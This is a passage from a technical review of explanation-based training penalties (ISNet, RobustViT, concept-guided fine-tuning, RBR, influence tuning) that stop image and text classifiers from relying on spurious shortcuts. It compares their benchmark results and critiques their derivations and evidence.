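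Because of the division in the second step, the loss depends on the background's relevance relative to the object's, so a network cannot lower it by shrinking the whole heatmap.

The weighted average in the fourth step prevents a small mark from disappearing in a large clean background. If d is 0, only the pixel with the highest value counts, and if d is 1, all pixels count equally. Most experiments on large images used a d of 0.999. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, half the weight then falls on the 693 pixels with the highest values, or 1.4% of the image.

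With E = 1, the last step simplifies to ln(1 + r). A background score equal to the average relevance on the object gives a loss of 0.69, and one ten times as high gives 2.40. The loss keeps rising with r, but slowly enough that a few heatmaps with extreme values do not dominate the batch average.

L₂ keeps the heatmaps in a normal range. Without it, the network could satisfy L₁ with heatmaps that are zero everywhere, or with enormous relevance on the object. Let s be the total absolute relevance on the object:

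$$L_2 = \begin{cases} (C_1 - s)^2 / C_1^2 & s < C_1 \\ 0 & C_1 \le s \le C_2 \\ (s - C_2)^2 / C_1^2 & s > C_2 \end{cases}$$

Early in training, s can be far above C₂, which makes the gradient of the square very large, so *Faster ISNet* replaces the square with a straight line when s exceeds C₁ + C₂.

To set the range, the developer first trains an ordinary classifier of the same design for a few epochs, then computes the mean M and standard deviation S of the total absolute relevance of its heatmaps. C₁ is the larger of M/5 and M − 3S, and C₂ is the smaller of 25C₁ and M + 3S. The range depends on the architecture and the type of heatmap, so the developer has to measure again if either changes.

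### Why the winning class's heatmap is not enough

A classifier chooses the class with the highest logit, so a background feature can decide the result by lowering the logits of the other classes. Suppose the lungs in an X-ray give each of three classes a logit of 1, and a mark in the corner lowers two of them by 3. The softmax probability of the third class then rises from 0.33 to 0.91. The mark has no relevance in the third class's heatmap, because it didn't change that class's logit, and appears only as negative relevance in the heatmaps of the other two.

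Bassi and colleagues make a heatmap for every class and penalize absolute background relevance in all of them. If the penalty applied only to the winning class, the network could keep using the shortcut as evidence against the other classes.

Propagation rules that ignore negative evidence leave the same loophole. Bassi and colleagues report no success in preliminary experiments with LRP-γ, which they describe as ignoring negative evidence. LRP-αβ, which they reject because it lacks the theoretical basis of LRP-ε, also failed. They give no figures for either rule, so readers cannot judge how thorough the trials were. But the mechanism is plausible. Under LRP-z⁺, for example, x₂ in the unit above receives no relevance, so the penalty does not train the network to remove its effect.

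### Three variants with fewer heatmaps

The original ISNet needs one heatmap per class, so its training time grows with the number of classes. *Faster ISNet* introduces three variants that need only one or two heatmaps per image.

The Stochastic ISNet picks one logit at random for each image and penalizes that logit's LRP-ε heatmap. The highest logit has a 50% chance of being picked, and the other logits share the remaining 50% equally. With 120 classes, a uniform choice would pick the highest logit for fewer than 1% of images, so shortcuts that raise it would go almost unpenalized.

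The Selective ISNet replaces the logit with a quantity that depends on all the classes. If P_c is the softmax probability of class c, the heatmap explains:

$$\eta_c = \ln\frac{P_c}{1-P_c} = z_c - \ln\sum_{c' \ne c} e^{z_{c'}}$$

A mark that lowers every logit except z_c now appears in the heatmap, because it raises η_c. The variant uses the class with the lowest logit, whose probability is seldom near 0.5. The highest probability often is early in training, which puts η_c close to zero and makes the heatmap faint. A mark's effects on two other classes can still cancel if the classes are about equally probable and the mark raises one logit and lowers the other.

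LRP-Flex uses a bounded version of η_c for numerical stability, which adds 0.01 to both P_c and 1 − P_c before taking logarithms. This shrinks the heatmap values when the lowest probability is small. At a P_c of 0.001, they are 9% as large as those of the exact version. The relative background loss compensates for this, but the range from C₁ to C₂ has to be set using the same version of η_c.

The Dual ISNet starts from all the logits at once and produces joint heatmaps. A joint LRP-ε heatmap in effect explains the sum of the logits, which does not determine which class wins. It is unreliable by itself because positive and negative relevance can cancel. If a mark adds 2 to one logit and subtracts 2 from another, its joint relevance is 0, although it changes the gap between them by 4.

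The Dual ISNet therefore also penalizes a joint LRP-z⁺ heatmap, where relevance cannot cancel because it is all positive. According to *Faster ISNet*, this penalty removes the background's positive contributions, so the background relevance left in the LRP-ε heatmap is negative and cannot cancel either.

The argument has a gap when the background suppresses a hidden unit. Let h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), again at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and let x₂ be the background. Suppose h is the only input to two logits, with a weight of −1 for class A and 1 for class B. In the joint LRP-ε heatmap, h receives relevance −1 + 1 = 0, so x₂ gets none. In the joint LRP-z⁺ heatmap, h receives relevance from B but passes all of it to x₁. Both heatmaps show zero for x₂, yet setting x₂ to 0 would increase the difference between the logits from 2 to 4. In the LRP-ε heatmap, x₂ has zero relevance only if the cancellation at h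 is exact, which may be rare in a large network.

*Faster ISNet* also introduces LRP deep supervision, which applies the heatmap loss to intermediate layers. LRP produces a heatmap at every layer on its way to the input, and the method shrinks the mask to fit a few of them. In ResNet, a common family of image networks, it uses the heatmaps for the image itself and for the inputs to the four main stages and the final pooling layer. It then averages the losses, giving more weight to the highest ones. The idea is that the last few layers are easier to correct than the whole network, and correcting them makes the rest of the task easier.

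### Tests with the bias present, removed and reversed

Bassi and colleagues measure how much a network relies on a planted feature by testing it on three versions of the same test set. One version contains the feature as in training, one omits it, and one contains a feature that points to the wrong class. A network that ignores the feature scores the same on all three.

*Faster ISNet* applies this test to two data sets. In the MNIST digits, the position of one white pixel in the top row identifies the digit, and the reversed version puts the pixel in the position for the next digit. In Stanford Dogs, which has photographs of 120 breeds, a white number in the top left corner identifies the breed, and the reversed version uses a random number that shares no digit with the correct one. The digit scores below are accuracies, and the dog scores are AUCs, for which chance is 0.5.

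| Network | Digits: present | Digits: removed | Digits: reversed | Dogs: present | Dogs: removed | Dogs: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 65.4% | 12.4% | 1.000 | 0.547 | 0.454 |
| RRR | 97.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 0.941 | 0.569 | 0.465 |
| Original ISNet | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% | not trained | not trained | not trained |
| Dual ISNet | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
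| Selective ISNet | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.799 |
| Stochastic ISNet | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Segmentation, then classification | not trained | not trained | not trained | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

The last row is a pipeline in which one network erases the background and another classifies what is left.

The digit experiment hardly distinguishes the methods, since RRR lost only 0.3 percentage points when the white pixel was removed. On the dog images, RRR barely improved on the standard network, which *Faster ISNet* attributes to noisy input gradients in deep networks. None of the three ISNet variants relied on the number, but they differed in how well they classified the breeds. Deep supervision raised the Selective ISNet's score from 0.798 to 0.900 and the Stochastic ISNet's from 0.857 to 0.885. It did not help the Dual ISNet, whose score fell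 from 0.905 to 0.895.

Ignoring the planted number explains only part of the result on the dogs. A standard network trained without the numbers reached only 0.809, well below the Dual ISNet and the pipeline, probably because the masks also removed the natural backgrounds. There were only 80 training images per breed, and every network started from random weights, so information about the dog's location would help considerably. The benefit might be smaller for a network that already has good features from pretraining.

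The reversed version matters because removing the feature can make a biased network look unbiased. In an earlier experiment, Bassi and colleagues planted geometric shapes in images of three dog breeds. With the shapes removed, RRR had a macro F1 of 0.548, close to ISNet's 0.553 and the 0.556 of a standard network trained without shapes. With misleading shapes, ISNet stayed at 0.548 but RRR fell to 0.299. RRR had learned to recognize the dogs, but it still relied on the shapes when they were present.

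None of these tests planted a dark mark. On the dog images, the Selective and Stochastic ISNets used LRP-ε even in the first layer, so black pixels had no relevance during training. The planted numbers were white, so the results do not show whether these versions would also learn to ignore black numbers.

### X-rays from other hospitals

Both papers also tested the method on a naturally occurring bias. Bassi and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs in chest X-rays. All the COVID-19 training images came from a hospital in Brescia, Italy, and all the others came from Stanford. A network could therefore recognize COVID-19 from any difference between the hospitals' images, such as printed letters at the edge. The test images came from hospitals not represented in the training set. Another network generated the lung masks.

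| Network | Macro F1 on outside hospitals |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.546 |
| RRR | 0.550 |
| Segmentation, then classification | 0.645 |
| Dual ISNet | 0.715 |
| Stochastic ISNet | 0.731 |
| Selective ISNet | 0.770 |
| Original ISNet | 0.773 |

The standard network classified 608 of the 1,295 pneumonia X-rays as COVID-19, while the original ISNet classified only 4 that way. But ISNet classified 157 of the 370 healthy X-rays as pneumonia. The healthy and pneumonia images used in training came from the same hospital, so the network couldn't use the hospital to tell them apart, and the penalty had less to correct.

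Each class in the test set again came from different hospitals, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Scanners can differ in the contrast they produce inside the lungs, where the mask lets the network use those differences. A good score could therefore reflect a lucky match between hospitals as well as better recognition of disease. The planted features are cleaner evidence that the penalty works as intended.

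The ranking of the ISNet variants is also uncertain. The reported errors of about 0.01 are calculated from each network's table of right and wrong answers, so they reflect the choice of test images but not the variation between training runs. In the dog experiment without deep supervision, the Dual ISNet was the best variant and the Selective ISNet was the worst. Their positions were reversed on the X-rays.

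On tuberculosis X-rays from outside hospitals, the original ISNet had an AUC of 0.809, compared with 0.728 for RRR, 0.667 for the pipeline and 0.576 for the standard network. On images from the training sources, however, the standard network did better, with a macro F1 above 0.985 compared with 0.974 for ISNet.

Bassi and Cavalli, who developed ISNet, took part in both sets of comparisons, which included training the rival methods. They tuned the penalties for ISNet and RRR the same way, using validation images without the feature in the planted-feature tests. This makes the comparison fairer, but a result from researchers with no stake in ISNet would be stronger evidence.

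### Relevance penalties for vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. Attention alone does not protect against shortcuts. On the dogs with planted numbers, a standard vision transformer's AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.578 when the numbers were removed. LRP-Flex doesn't apply to vision transformers because they contain non-ReLU operations that its derivation does not cover.

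Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf proposed a relevance penalty for vision transformers in *Optimizing relevance maps of vision transformers improves robustness* (2022). Their method, RobustViT, fine-tunes a trained classifier with masks that separate the object from the background. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein build on Chefer et al.'s code but replace the whole-object masks with masks of the object's characteristic parts, such as a bird's beak and wings.

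The masks require no manual work. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposes visual concepts for each class, and a segmentation tool, GroundedSAM, locates them in the images. Elisha and colleagues checked each concept on 30 images per class and discarded those that the tool found in too few images. This left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes. The mask S for an image is the union of the regions where the tool finds these concepts.

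Relevance comes from AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. The printed rule passes relevance Φ from patch j in one layer to patch i in the layer below according to the attention weights A:

$$\Phi_i^{(\ell-1)} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}^{(\ell)}}{\sum_k A_{kj}^{(\ell)} + \varepsilon}\; \Phi_j^{(\ell)}$$

This cannot be the full procedure, because Elisha and colleagues write that AttnLRP also covers the layers between the attention steps. Anyone reproducing the method should work from their code.

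The loss treats each relevance value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as if it were a prediction of whether the patch belongs to a concept:

$$L_{\text{in}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S}\log \Phi_p \qquad\qquad L_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p \in \bar S}\log (1-\Phi_p)$$

$$L = 0.8\,\big(0.5\,L_{\text{in}} + 1.2\,L_{\text{out}}\big) + 0.2\,L_{\text{cls}}$$

Here S̄ is everything outside the mask. L_out suppresses relevance there, as ISNet does in the background, and L_in raises relevance on the concepts. Ross and colleagues had decided against raising input gradients in this way. L_cls is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the class it currently predicts. Elisha and colleagues say this keeps the network consistent with the original model, but the printed formula uses the predictions of the network being trained, so if a prediction changes, the loss reinforces the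 new one.

The relevance map explains only one class. Attention weights are never negative, so the printed rule produces no negative relevance from a positive class score. The background could still influence the result by lowering the scores of other classes, according to the reasoning behind ISNet.

Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned three vision transformers and one convolutional network on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, three from each of the 500 classes. They then tested them on the ordinary ImageNet validation set and on harder collections. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard models get wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. For ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, they also tried the same loss with masks of the whole object:

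| ViT-B | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.53% | 16.09% | 35.12% |
| Object masks | 80.25% | 24.12% | 41.70% |
| Concept masks | 82.57% | 26.05% | 42.29% |

Fine-tuning helped considerably on the harder photographs, but object masks alone produced about four fifths of the gain on ImageNet-A and nine tenths on ObjectNet. The further gain from concepts is also less certain than it looks, because ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A with concept masks varies between experiments by about as much as the 1.93 points between the two kinds of mask. It is 26.05% in this comparison, 27.76% in the main results and 24.11% in the test that removes parts of the loss.

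The evidence for suppressing relevance outside the mask is stronger. Removing L_out lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.11% to 19.14%, whereas removing L_in left it at 24.10%. The benefit also extended to classes that were not in the fine-tuning data, where accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by an average of 7.98 points across the four networks, compared with 7.31 points for the classes in the data.

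These collections differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs in many ways at once, so they measure reliance on the background less directly than a planted feature does. Elisha and colleagues did not report a test that compared results with a feature present, removed and reversed.

Automatically generated concepts also create a risk that hand-drawn object masks avoid. Elisha and colleagues count context as useful evidence, such as water for recognizing a duck. But if the network must also recognize ducks on land, water is a spurious feature, and L_in would encourage the network to rely on it. For specialized fields such as medical imaging, they warn that GPT-4o-mini's concepts may be imprecise or incomplete and recommend a specialized language model or a list compiled by experts.

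## Constraining influence functions

Contextual decomposition (CD) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) score how parts of an input contribute to a network's output, taking the network's weights as given. Influence functions concern how training produced those weights. Shao and colleagues used influence functions to build a penalty called right for better reasons (RBR), which treats a feature as important if changing it in a training example would change what the network learns.

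### The effect of changing a training input

Let z be a training example with input x, and let L(z, θ) be its loss. Let θ̂ be the weights that minimize the average loss over n examples. At this minimum, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights is zero. A small change δ in x then has the following effect:

1. The gradient of this example's loss changes by the mixed derivative ∇ₓ∇_θL times δ. Because the example is one of n, the average gradient changes by 1/n of that amount.
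2. The weights have to move by some amount Δθ to bring the average gradient back to zero. This move changes the gradient by HΔθ, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the weights.
3. The two changes have to cancel, which gives Δθ.

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1}\, \big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)\big]\, \delta$$

Koh and Liang reach the same formula by gradually shifting weight in the loss from the original example to the changed one. The mixed derivative is a table with one row per model weight and one column per input value. Each entry is the rate at which that model weight's gradient changes with that input value.

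The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights. Suppose the loss on that data has a curvature of 1 along one weight and 0.01 along another. The same change in the gradient then moves the second weight 100 times as far.

Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the effect on that example's loss, apart from the factor 1/n:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

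This yields one number per input value of the training example, so it can serve as an attribution. The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex in the weights, which is true of regularized logistic regression but not of neural networks. With n training examples and p weights, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, so Koh and Liang approximate the effect of the inverse Hessian with repeated Hessian-vector products.

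### What RBR keeps

Shao and colleagues replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves the mixed derivative. They also have no test example to work with during training, so they add up the mixed derivative instead. They do not spell out what the sum runs over, but it has to run over the weights to give one number per feature. For feature d of example n, with j running over the weights:

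$$I_{nd} = \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 L(z_n, \theta)}{\partial x_{nd}\, \partial \theta_j}$$

RBR multiplies this influence term by the input gradient g that RRR penalizes, applies the mask A and squares the result:

$$L_{\text{RBR}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n,d}\big(A_{nd}\, I_{nd}\, g_{nd}\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Shao and colleagues justify dropping the Hessian on the grounds that they mainly want to know which changes to an input would update the model most, and they regard the mixed derivative as the part that shows this.

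Without the inverse Hessian, an influence function is a poor estimate of what retraining would do. Koh and Liang demonstrated this on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every image with the other label appeared harmful, but many images with the same label were actually harmful. They studied the removal of whole images, not changes to pixels, but the inverse Hessian is missing in both cases.

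The mixed derivative is better justified as a description of a single training step. Gradient descent moves the weights by −η∇_θL, where η is the learning rate. If x changes by δ, that step changes by −η[∇ₓ∇_θL]δ, with no Hessian involved. TracIn, an established method that estimates influence from gradients at saved checkpoints, makes the same simplification. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that TracIn needs no inverse Hessian when it uses one checkpoint.

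The sum over the weights is harder to defend. In the full formula, the test gradient scales each weight's entry by how that weight affects a prediction. RBR counts every weight equally, so positive and negative entries can cancel. The sum also depends on details that don't affect the output. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it changes the sum but leaves every prediction unchanged.

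### A logistic regression with two inputs

An invented example, not one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, shows how the two factors behave. A logistic regression has two inputs, weights w₁ and w₂ and no bias. Let p be the probability it gives to label 1. Differentiating the cross-entropy gives:

$$I_d = (p - y) + p(1-p)\,w_d\,(x_1 + x_2) \qquad\qquad g_d = (1-2p)\,w_d$$

Take x = (1, 1), a label of 1 and both weights equal to 1. Then p is 0.881, the influence term is −0.119 + 0.210 = 0.091, and the input gradient is −0.762. The squared product is 0.0048. Now let x₂ be the spurious feature, and vary its weight while w₁ stays at 1:

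| w₂ | p | Influence term for x₂ | Input gradient for x₂ | Squared product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | −0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.832 | 0.000 | −0.398 | 0.0000 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.091 | −0.762 | 0.0048 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.088 | −2.89 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.99998 | 0.0003 | −10.0 | 0.00001 |

When w₂ is 0, the output does not depend on x₂, but the influence term is still −0.269 because changing x₂ in the training example would change the next update to w₂. Penalizing the influence term alone would therefore penalize the model for a feature it does not use. The input gradient is zero here, so its product with the influence term is also zero, which is a good reason for RBR to include the gradient.

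But the product can also be zero for a feature that the model uses. When w₂ is about 0.60, the entries for the two weights cancel and the penalty is zero, although setting x₂ to 0 would lower p from 0.83 to 0.73. Starting from w₂ = 1, gradient descent on this penalty alone would stop there. With many training examples, an exact zero is unlikely because the cancellation happens at a different weight for each example.

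The last row points to a more general problem, which is that the RBR penalty can become small when the model is confident and correct. The example then has almost no loss, so changing its input hardly changes the next update. Above a w₂ of about 2.5, increasing the weight lowers the RBR penalty, while the RRR penalty keeps rising, from 0.58 at a weight of 1 to 100 at a weight of 10. A spurious feature that perfectly predicts the training labels makes a network confident and correct, so the RBR penalty can be small even though the network relies on that feature. The term on the squared weights counteracts this, but it seems safer to apply RBR from the start of training than to a network that has already learned the shortcut.

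Shao and colleagues see the same behavior as a strength. They plotted both attributions for small networks on two-dimensional data and found that the product concentrated around the decision boundary, while input gradients were blurry across the whole plane. The sharper picture of the boundary helps a person reading the explanation, but it also means that a penalty has a weaker signal on every example far from the boundary.

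### Toy colors and Decoy MNIST

Shao and colleagues first tested RBR on the toy color images from Ross and colleagues, using a network with one hidden layer of 30 units. When they penalized either the corner rule or the top-middle rule, the network switched to the other. On 25 randomly chosen test images, the RBR explanations matched the intended rule more completely than the RRR explanations, which sometimes missed part or all of it.

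In this comparison, Shao and colleagues explained the RBR network with influence functions and the RRR network with input gradients, so the cleaner pictures could come from the explanation method rather than a better network.

Their comparison of training speed avoids this problem because it uses test accuracy. Without a penalty, a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 units reached 100% accuracy on the Decoy MNIST training images, but its test accuracy fell to chance. Test accuracy improved in far fewer epochs with RBR than with RRR, though each epoch took somewhat longer. Results were similar on a version of the toy colors with an added patch whose color revealed the label.

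The speed also depends on the penalty weight λ, which Shao and colleagues chose for each method by comparing the sizes of the prediction loss and the penalty. On Decoy MNIST they used 0.001 for RBR and 10 for RRR, and on photographs they used 10⁷ for RBR and 1 for RRR. A different λ might have made RRR faster, so these curves are only moderate evidence that the influence term itself speeds up the correction.

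### Source tags and diseased leaves

The two more realistic experiments used VGG-16, a 16-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet. In the first, Shao and colleagues used photographs of horses and dogs from PASCAL VOC 2007 and masked the source tags. The second used photographs of leaf tissue lying on a nutrient solution. Some leaves were healthy, and researchers had infected the others with *Cercospora*, a fungus that causes leaf spots. The network often relied on the border of the solution, so Shao and colleagues masked the background.

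After training, saliency maps looked better with RBR than with RRR. On the horse photographs, both penalties removed the tag from the map, but only RBR's maps overlapped well with the horse or its rider. On the leaves, RBR's maps highlighted the diseased spots more reliably than RRR's.

Shao and colleagues then tested the networks without relying on an explanation method. They made two altered copies of each test set, one with the masked region randomized and one with everything else randomized. A corrected network should do well when only the misleading region is randomized, and badly when only that region is intact. Chance performance is 50% in both tasks.

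| Test images | Randomized part | Desired accuracy | No penalty | RRR | RBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs | Source tag | High | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Horses and dogs | Everything except the tag | Low | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Leaves | Background | High | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Leaves | Leaf tissue | Low | 70% | 54% | 51% |

On the leaves, RBR did better than RRR by both criteria. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when only the background was intact, so the network had largely stopped using the background. But its accuracy with the background randomized was still poor, at 62%. The unpenalized network scored well above that on the ordinary test set (Shao and colleagues give 82% in one place and 87% in another), so much of its accuracy there had come from the background.

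The horse and dog results are mixed. With the tag randomized, RBR was three percentage points better than RRR. With only the tag region intact, where the goal is low accuracy, RBR scored 76%, compared with 65% for RRR and 74% for the unpenalized network. Shao and colleagues describe RRR as showing a similar pattern with lower accuracy, but by their second criterion RRR corrected the network better than RBR did.

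This also conflicts with the saliency maps, which no longer highlighted the tag after RBR training. The network could evidently still use the tag. But images that are noise except for the corner are unlike anything in the training data, so the network may not rely on the tag when a horse is visible. Testing it on photographs of horses with a dog's source tag would have shown whether it does, as the reversed features did for ISNet. The table also has no error ranges, so the three-point advantage with the tag randomized may not be meaningful.

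### The adversarial test

Shao and colleagues also claim that RBR makes networks more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. They tested this by training networks with six hidden layers on MNIST and the toy colors, setting the mask to 1 everywhere so that the penalty applied to every feature, not just a spurious one. As the changes grew, RBR's accuracy fell only slightly, while the accuracy of RRR and the unpenalized network fell sharply.

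For their attack, Shao and colleagues modified the fast gradient sign method, replacing the gradient of the loss with the influence function. The standard method uses the sign of the gradient to change each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The sign of the influence function can give the opposite direction. In the logistic regression above, lowering x₂ always raises the loss when w₂ is positive, but the influence term for x₂ is positive when w₂ is 1 and negative when w₂ is 0.3. Whichever sign convention the attack follows, it would improve the prediction in one of the two cases.

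RBR also trains directly on the quantity that the attack depends on, so training may have made this particular attack uninformative without making the network harder to fool. The ordinary gradient attack would be a fairer test.

### Influence tuning

*Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) penalizes a network when a shared spurious feature makes one training example more influential on another. Each example only needs a label for the version of the spurious feature it contains, not a mask, so the feature can be a property of the whole input, such as word order.

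They measure the influence of a training example on a probe, another example from the training set, by the cosine similarity of their loss gradients:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{probe}}) = \frac{\nabla_\theta L(z)\cdot \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{probe}})}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{probe}})\rVert}$$

Like RBR, this leaves out the inverse Hessian. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients keeps a few outliers with very large gradients from dominating every comparison.

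For each probe, the method draws k examples A₁ to A_k that have the same class and the same spurious feature as the probe. It draws another k examples, B₁ to B_k, that have the same class but a different spurious feature. If the network ignores the spurious feature, both groups should influence the probe equally, so the loss is the squared difference between their averages:

$$J = \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{I}(z_{A_i}, z_{\text{probe}}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{I}(z_{B_i}, z_{\text{probe}})\Big)^2$$

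Training alternates between steps on the ordinary prediction loss and steps on J. J contains gradients, so training on it requires double backpropagation. Embedding tuning, a variant that takes less compute, uses only the last layer's weights for the correct class. The influence then reduces to the cosine similarity between the vectors that the network computes for the two texts, so ordinary backpropagation is enough.

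Han and Tsvetkov fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on two data sets with planted shortcuts. In TextLen, the task is to tell short sentences from long ones, and a prefix of "Negative." or "Positive." matches the class in 90% of the training sentences but only half of the test sentences. In MSGS, the class depends on whether the main verb ends in "-ing", but a surface feature, such as whether "the" or "a" comes first, predicts the class in 99.7% of the training sentences and 66.7% of the test sentences. The baseline, adversarial training, adds a second classifier that predicts the spurious feature and trains BERT to make that classifier fail.

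| Method | TextLen test accuracy | MSGS test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.00% | 75.33% |
| Adversarial training | 78.44% | 83.41% |
| Influence tuning | 80.48% | 88.23% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.20% | 87.45% |
| Fine-tuning without the prefix | 84.96% | not tested |

Each figure is an average over five runs. Both of Han and Tsvetkov's methods were significantly better than ordinary fine-tuning on both data sets. Han and Tsvetkov report no significance test against adversarial training, and the runs varied a lot. On MSGS, adversarial training's eight-point gain over fine-tuning was not significant (p = 0.179). The two methods' advantage over adversarial training is therefore plausible but uncertain.

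Influence tuning also had to repeat the correction. On TextLen, each round brought the difference between the two groups close to zero, but it grew again during the ordinary steps that followed. At the end, the average difference was 0.035, compared with 0.093 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.019 for a network trained without the prefixes.

The method depends on exceptions to the spurious pattern in the training data. In Decoy MNIST, every seven has the same shade of gray in its corner, so there would be no second group to compare. MSGS has about 15 exceptions among its 5,000 training sentences. Han and Tsvetkov report that influence tuning still reached 81.74% on MSGS when a random 5% of the sentences had spurious-feature labels. This result is hard to interpret because such a sample would contain fewer than one exception on average. Han and Tsvetkov also left out runs that failed to fit the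 training data.

Where exceptions exist, influence tuning can express feedback that RBR cannot, such as "color is not relevant". A developer could label each image by color and form the groups from those labels, though Han and Tsvetkov tested the method only on text.

### How accurate influence estimates are

Researchers usually check an influence estimate by removing a training example, retraining the model and comparing the actual change with the predicted one. The two agree closely for logistic regression, but *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reports that for neural networks the agreement depends heavily on the network and how it was trained. In a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it.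 In another test, widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also had lower correlations.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offer a more favorable interpretation. They attribute most of the mismatch to three differences between what the formula describes and what retraining does:

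- Retraining starts from fresh weights, while the formula describes a small move from the trained ones.
- Implementations add a constant to the Hessian so that they can invert it, which in effect holds the weights near their current values.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining also changes the weights simply by continuing to fit the data.

Bae and colleagues compared influence function estimates with the results of a procedure that removes a training example's contribution but penalizes changes to the network's other predictions and to its weights. For a small network on MNIST, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the results of this procedure and 0.01 with those of retraining from scratch. For a 20-layer ResNet, the correlations were 0.76 and −0.06. On this account, influence functions are good at estimating the effects of small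 changes near the current network, which is a narrower task than predicting the results of retraining.

Schioppa and colleagues found that even this local accuracy fades as training continues. They gave one training example slightly less weight, continued training and compared the resulting changes in loss with the predictions. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For a ResNet, it was lower from the start and also declined.

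Most of these problems do not affect RBR, because it computes no Hessian and does not predict the effect of retraining. Its mixed derivative is exact for the current weights and is recomputed throughout training, so it does not become outdated. The same is true of the gradient cosines in influence tuning. But RBR's differences from influence functions also mean that their statistical theory cannot be used to justify it. Experiments have to show whether a lower score means less reliance on the feature, and the horse and dog results suggest that it sometimes doesn't.

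The doubts matter more if a developer uses full influence functions to check a network after correcting it. An explanation penalty is part of the loss that produced the weights, so the Hessian and the mixed derivative should both include it. *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning* (2026) examines the related case of training that must satisfy fixed constraints, such as a fairness requirement on an image classifier. Standard influence functions, and a version that treats the constraints as penalties, were substantially biased or predicted solutions that broke the constraints. An estimator that accounted for the constraints closely matched the results of retraining.

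## Choosing a penalty: what it can target and what it costs

Contextual decomposition (CD) gives a chosen group of features one score per class, which includes the effects of interactions within the group. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), right for better reasons (RBR) and the input-gradient penalty RRR score every feature separately, so they divide a joint effect among the features that produce it. This difference affects which shortcuts a penalty can remove and how much computation training takes.

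### Joint effects

Two invented networks, each with two input pixels and no biases, show the difference. The first computes ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For positive inputs this is the smaller of the two values, so the network responds only when both pixels are bright. The second computes ReLU(x₂) and ignores x₁. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1:

| Network | CD score of x₁ | CD score of x₂ | CD score of the pair | LRP-0 relevance of x₁ | LRP-0 relevance of x₂ |
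|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first network, CD gives each pixel 0 and the pair 1, so the entire output is an interaction. The two networks have identical LRP-0 heatmaps and input gradients. Adding the relevance of both pixels gives the correct total for the pair, but doesn't show how much of it depends on the combination. RBR multiplies the gradient by an influence term, which may differ between the networks, but it doesn't score the pair either.

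Another weakness of a group score is that opposite contributions can cancel. Suppose printed letters in the corner of an X-ray add 2 to a logit and a dark border subtracts 2. If the developer treats the whole background as one group, its CD score is about 0, although either feature would mislead the network in an image without the other. ISNet, the classifier with an LRP penalty on the background, avoids this by taking the absolute value of each pixel's relevance before combining them. With CD, the developer would have to score the letters and the border as separate groups, which requires knowing about both.

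Some targets also need a score for every pixel. Erion and colleagues, for example, penalize differences between the attributions of neighboring pixels so that they vary smoothly across the image. They point out that contextual decomposition would need an extra forward pass for each feature, plus a backward pass through each result. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 50,176 extra forward passes and as many backward passes.

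### Color

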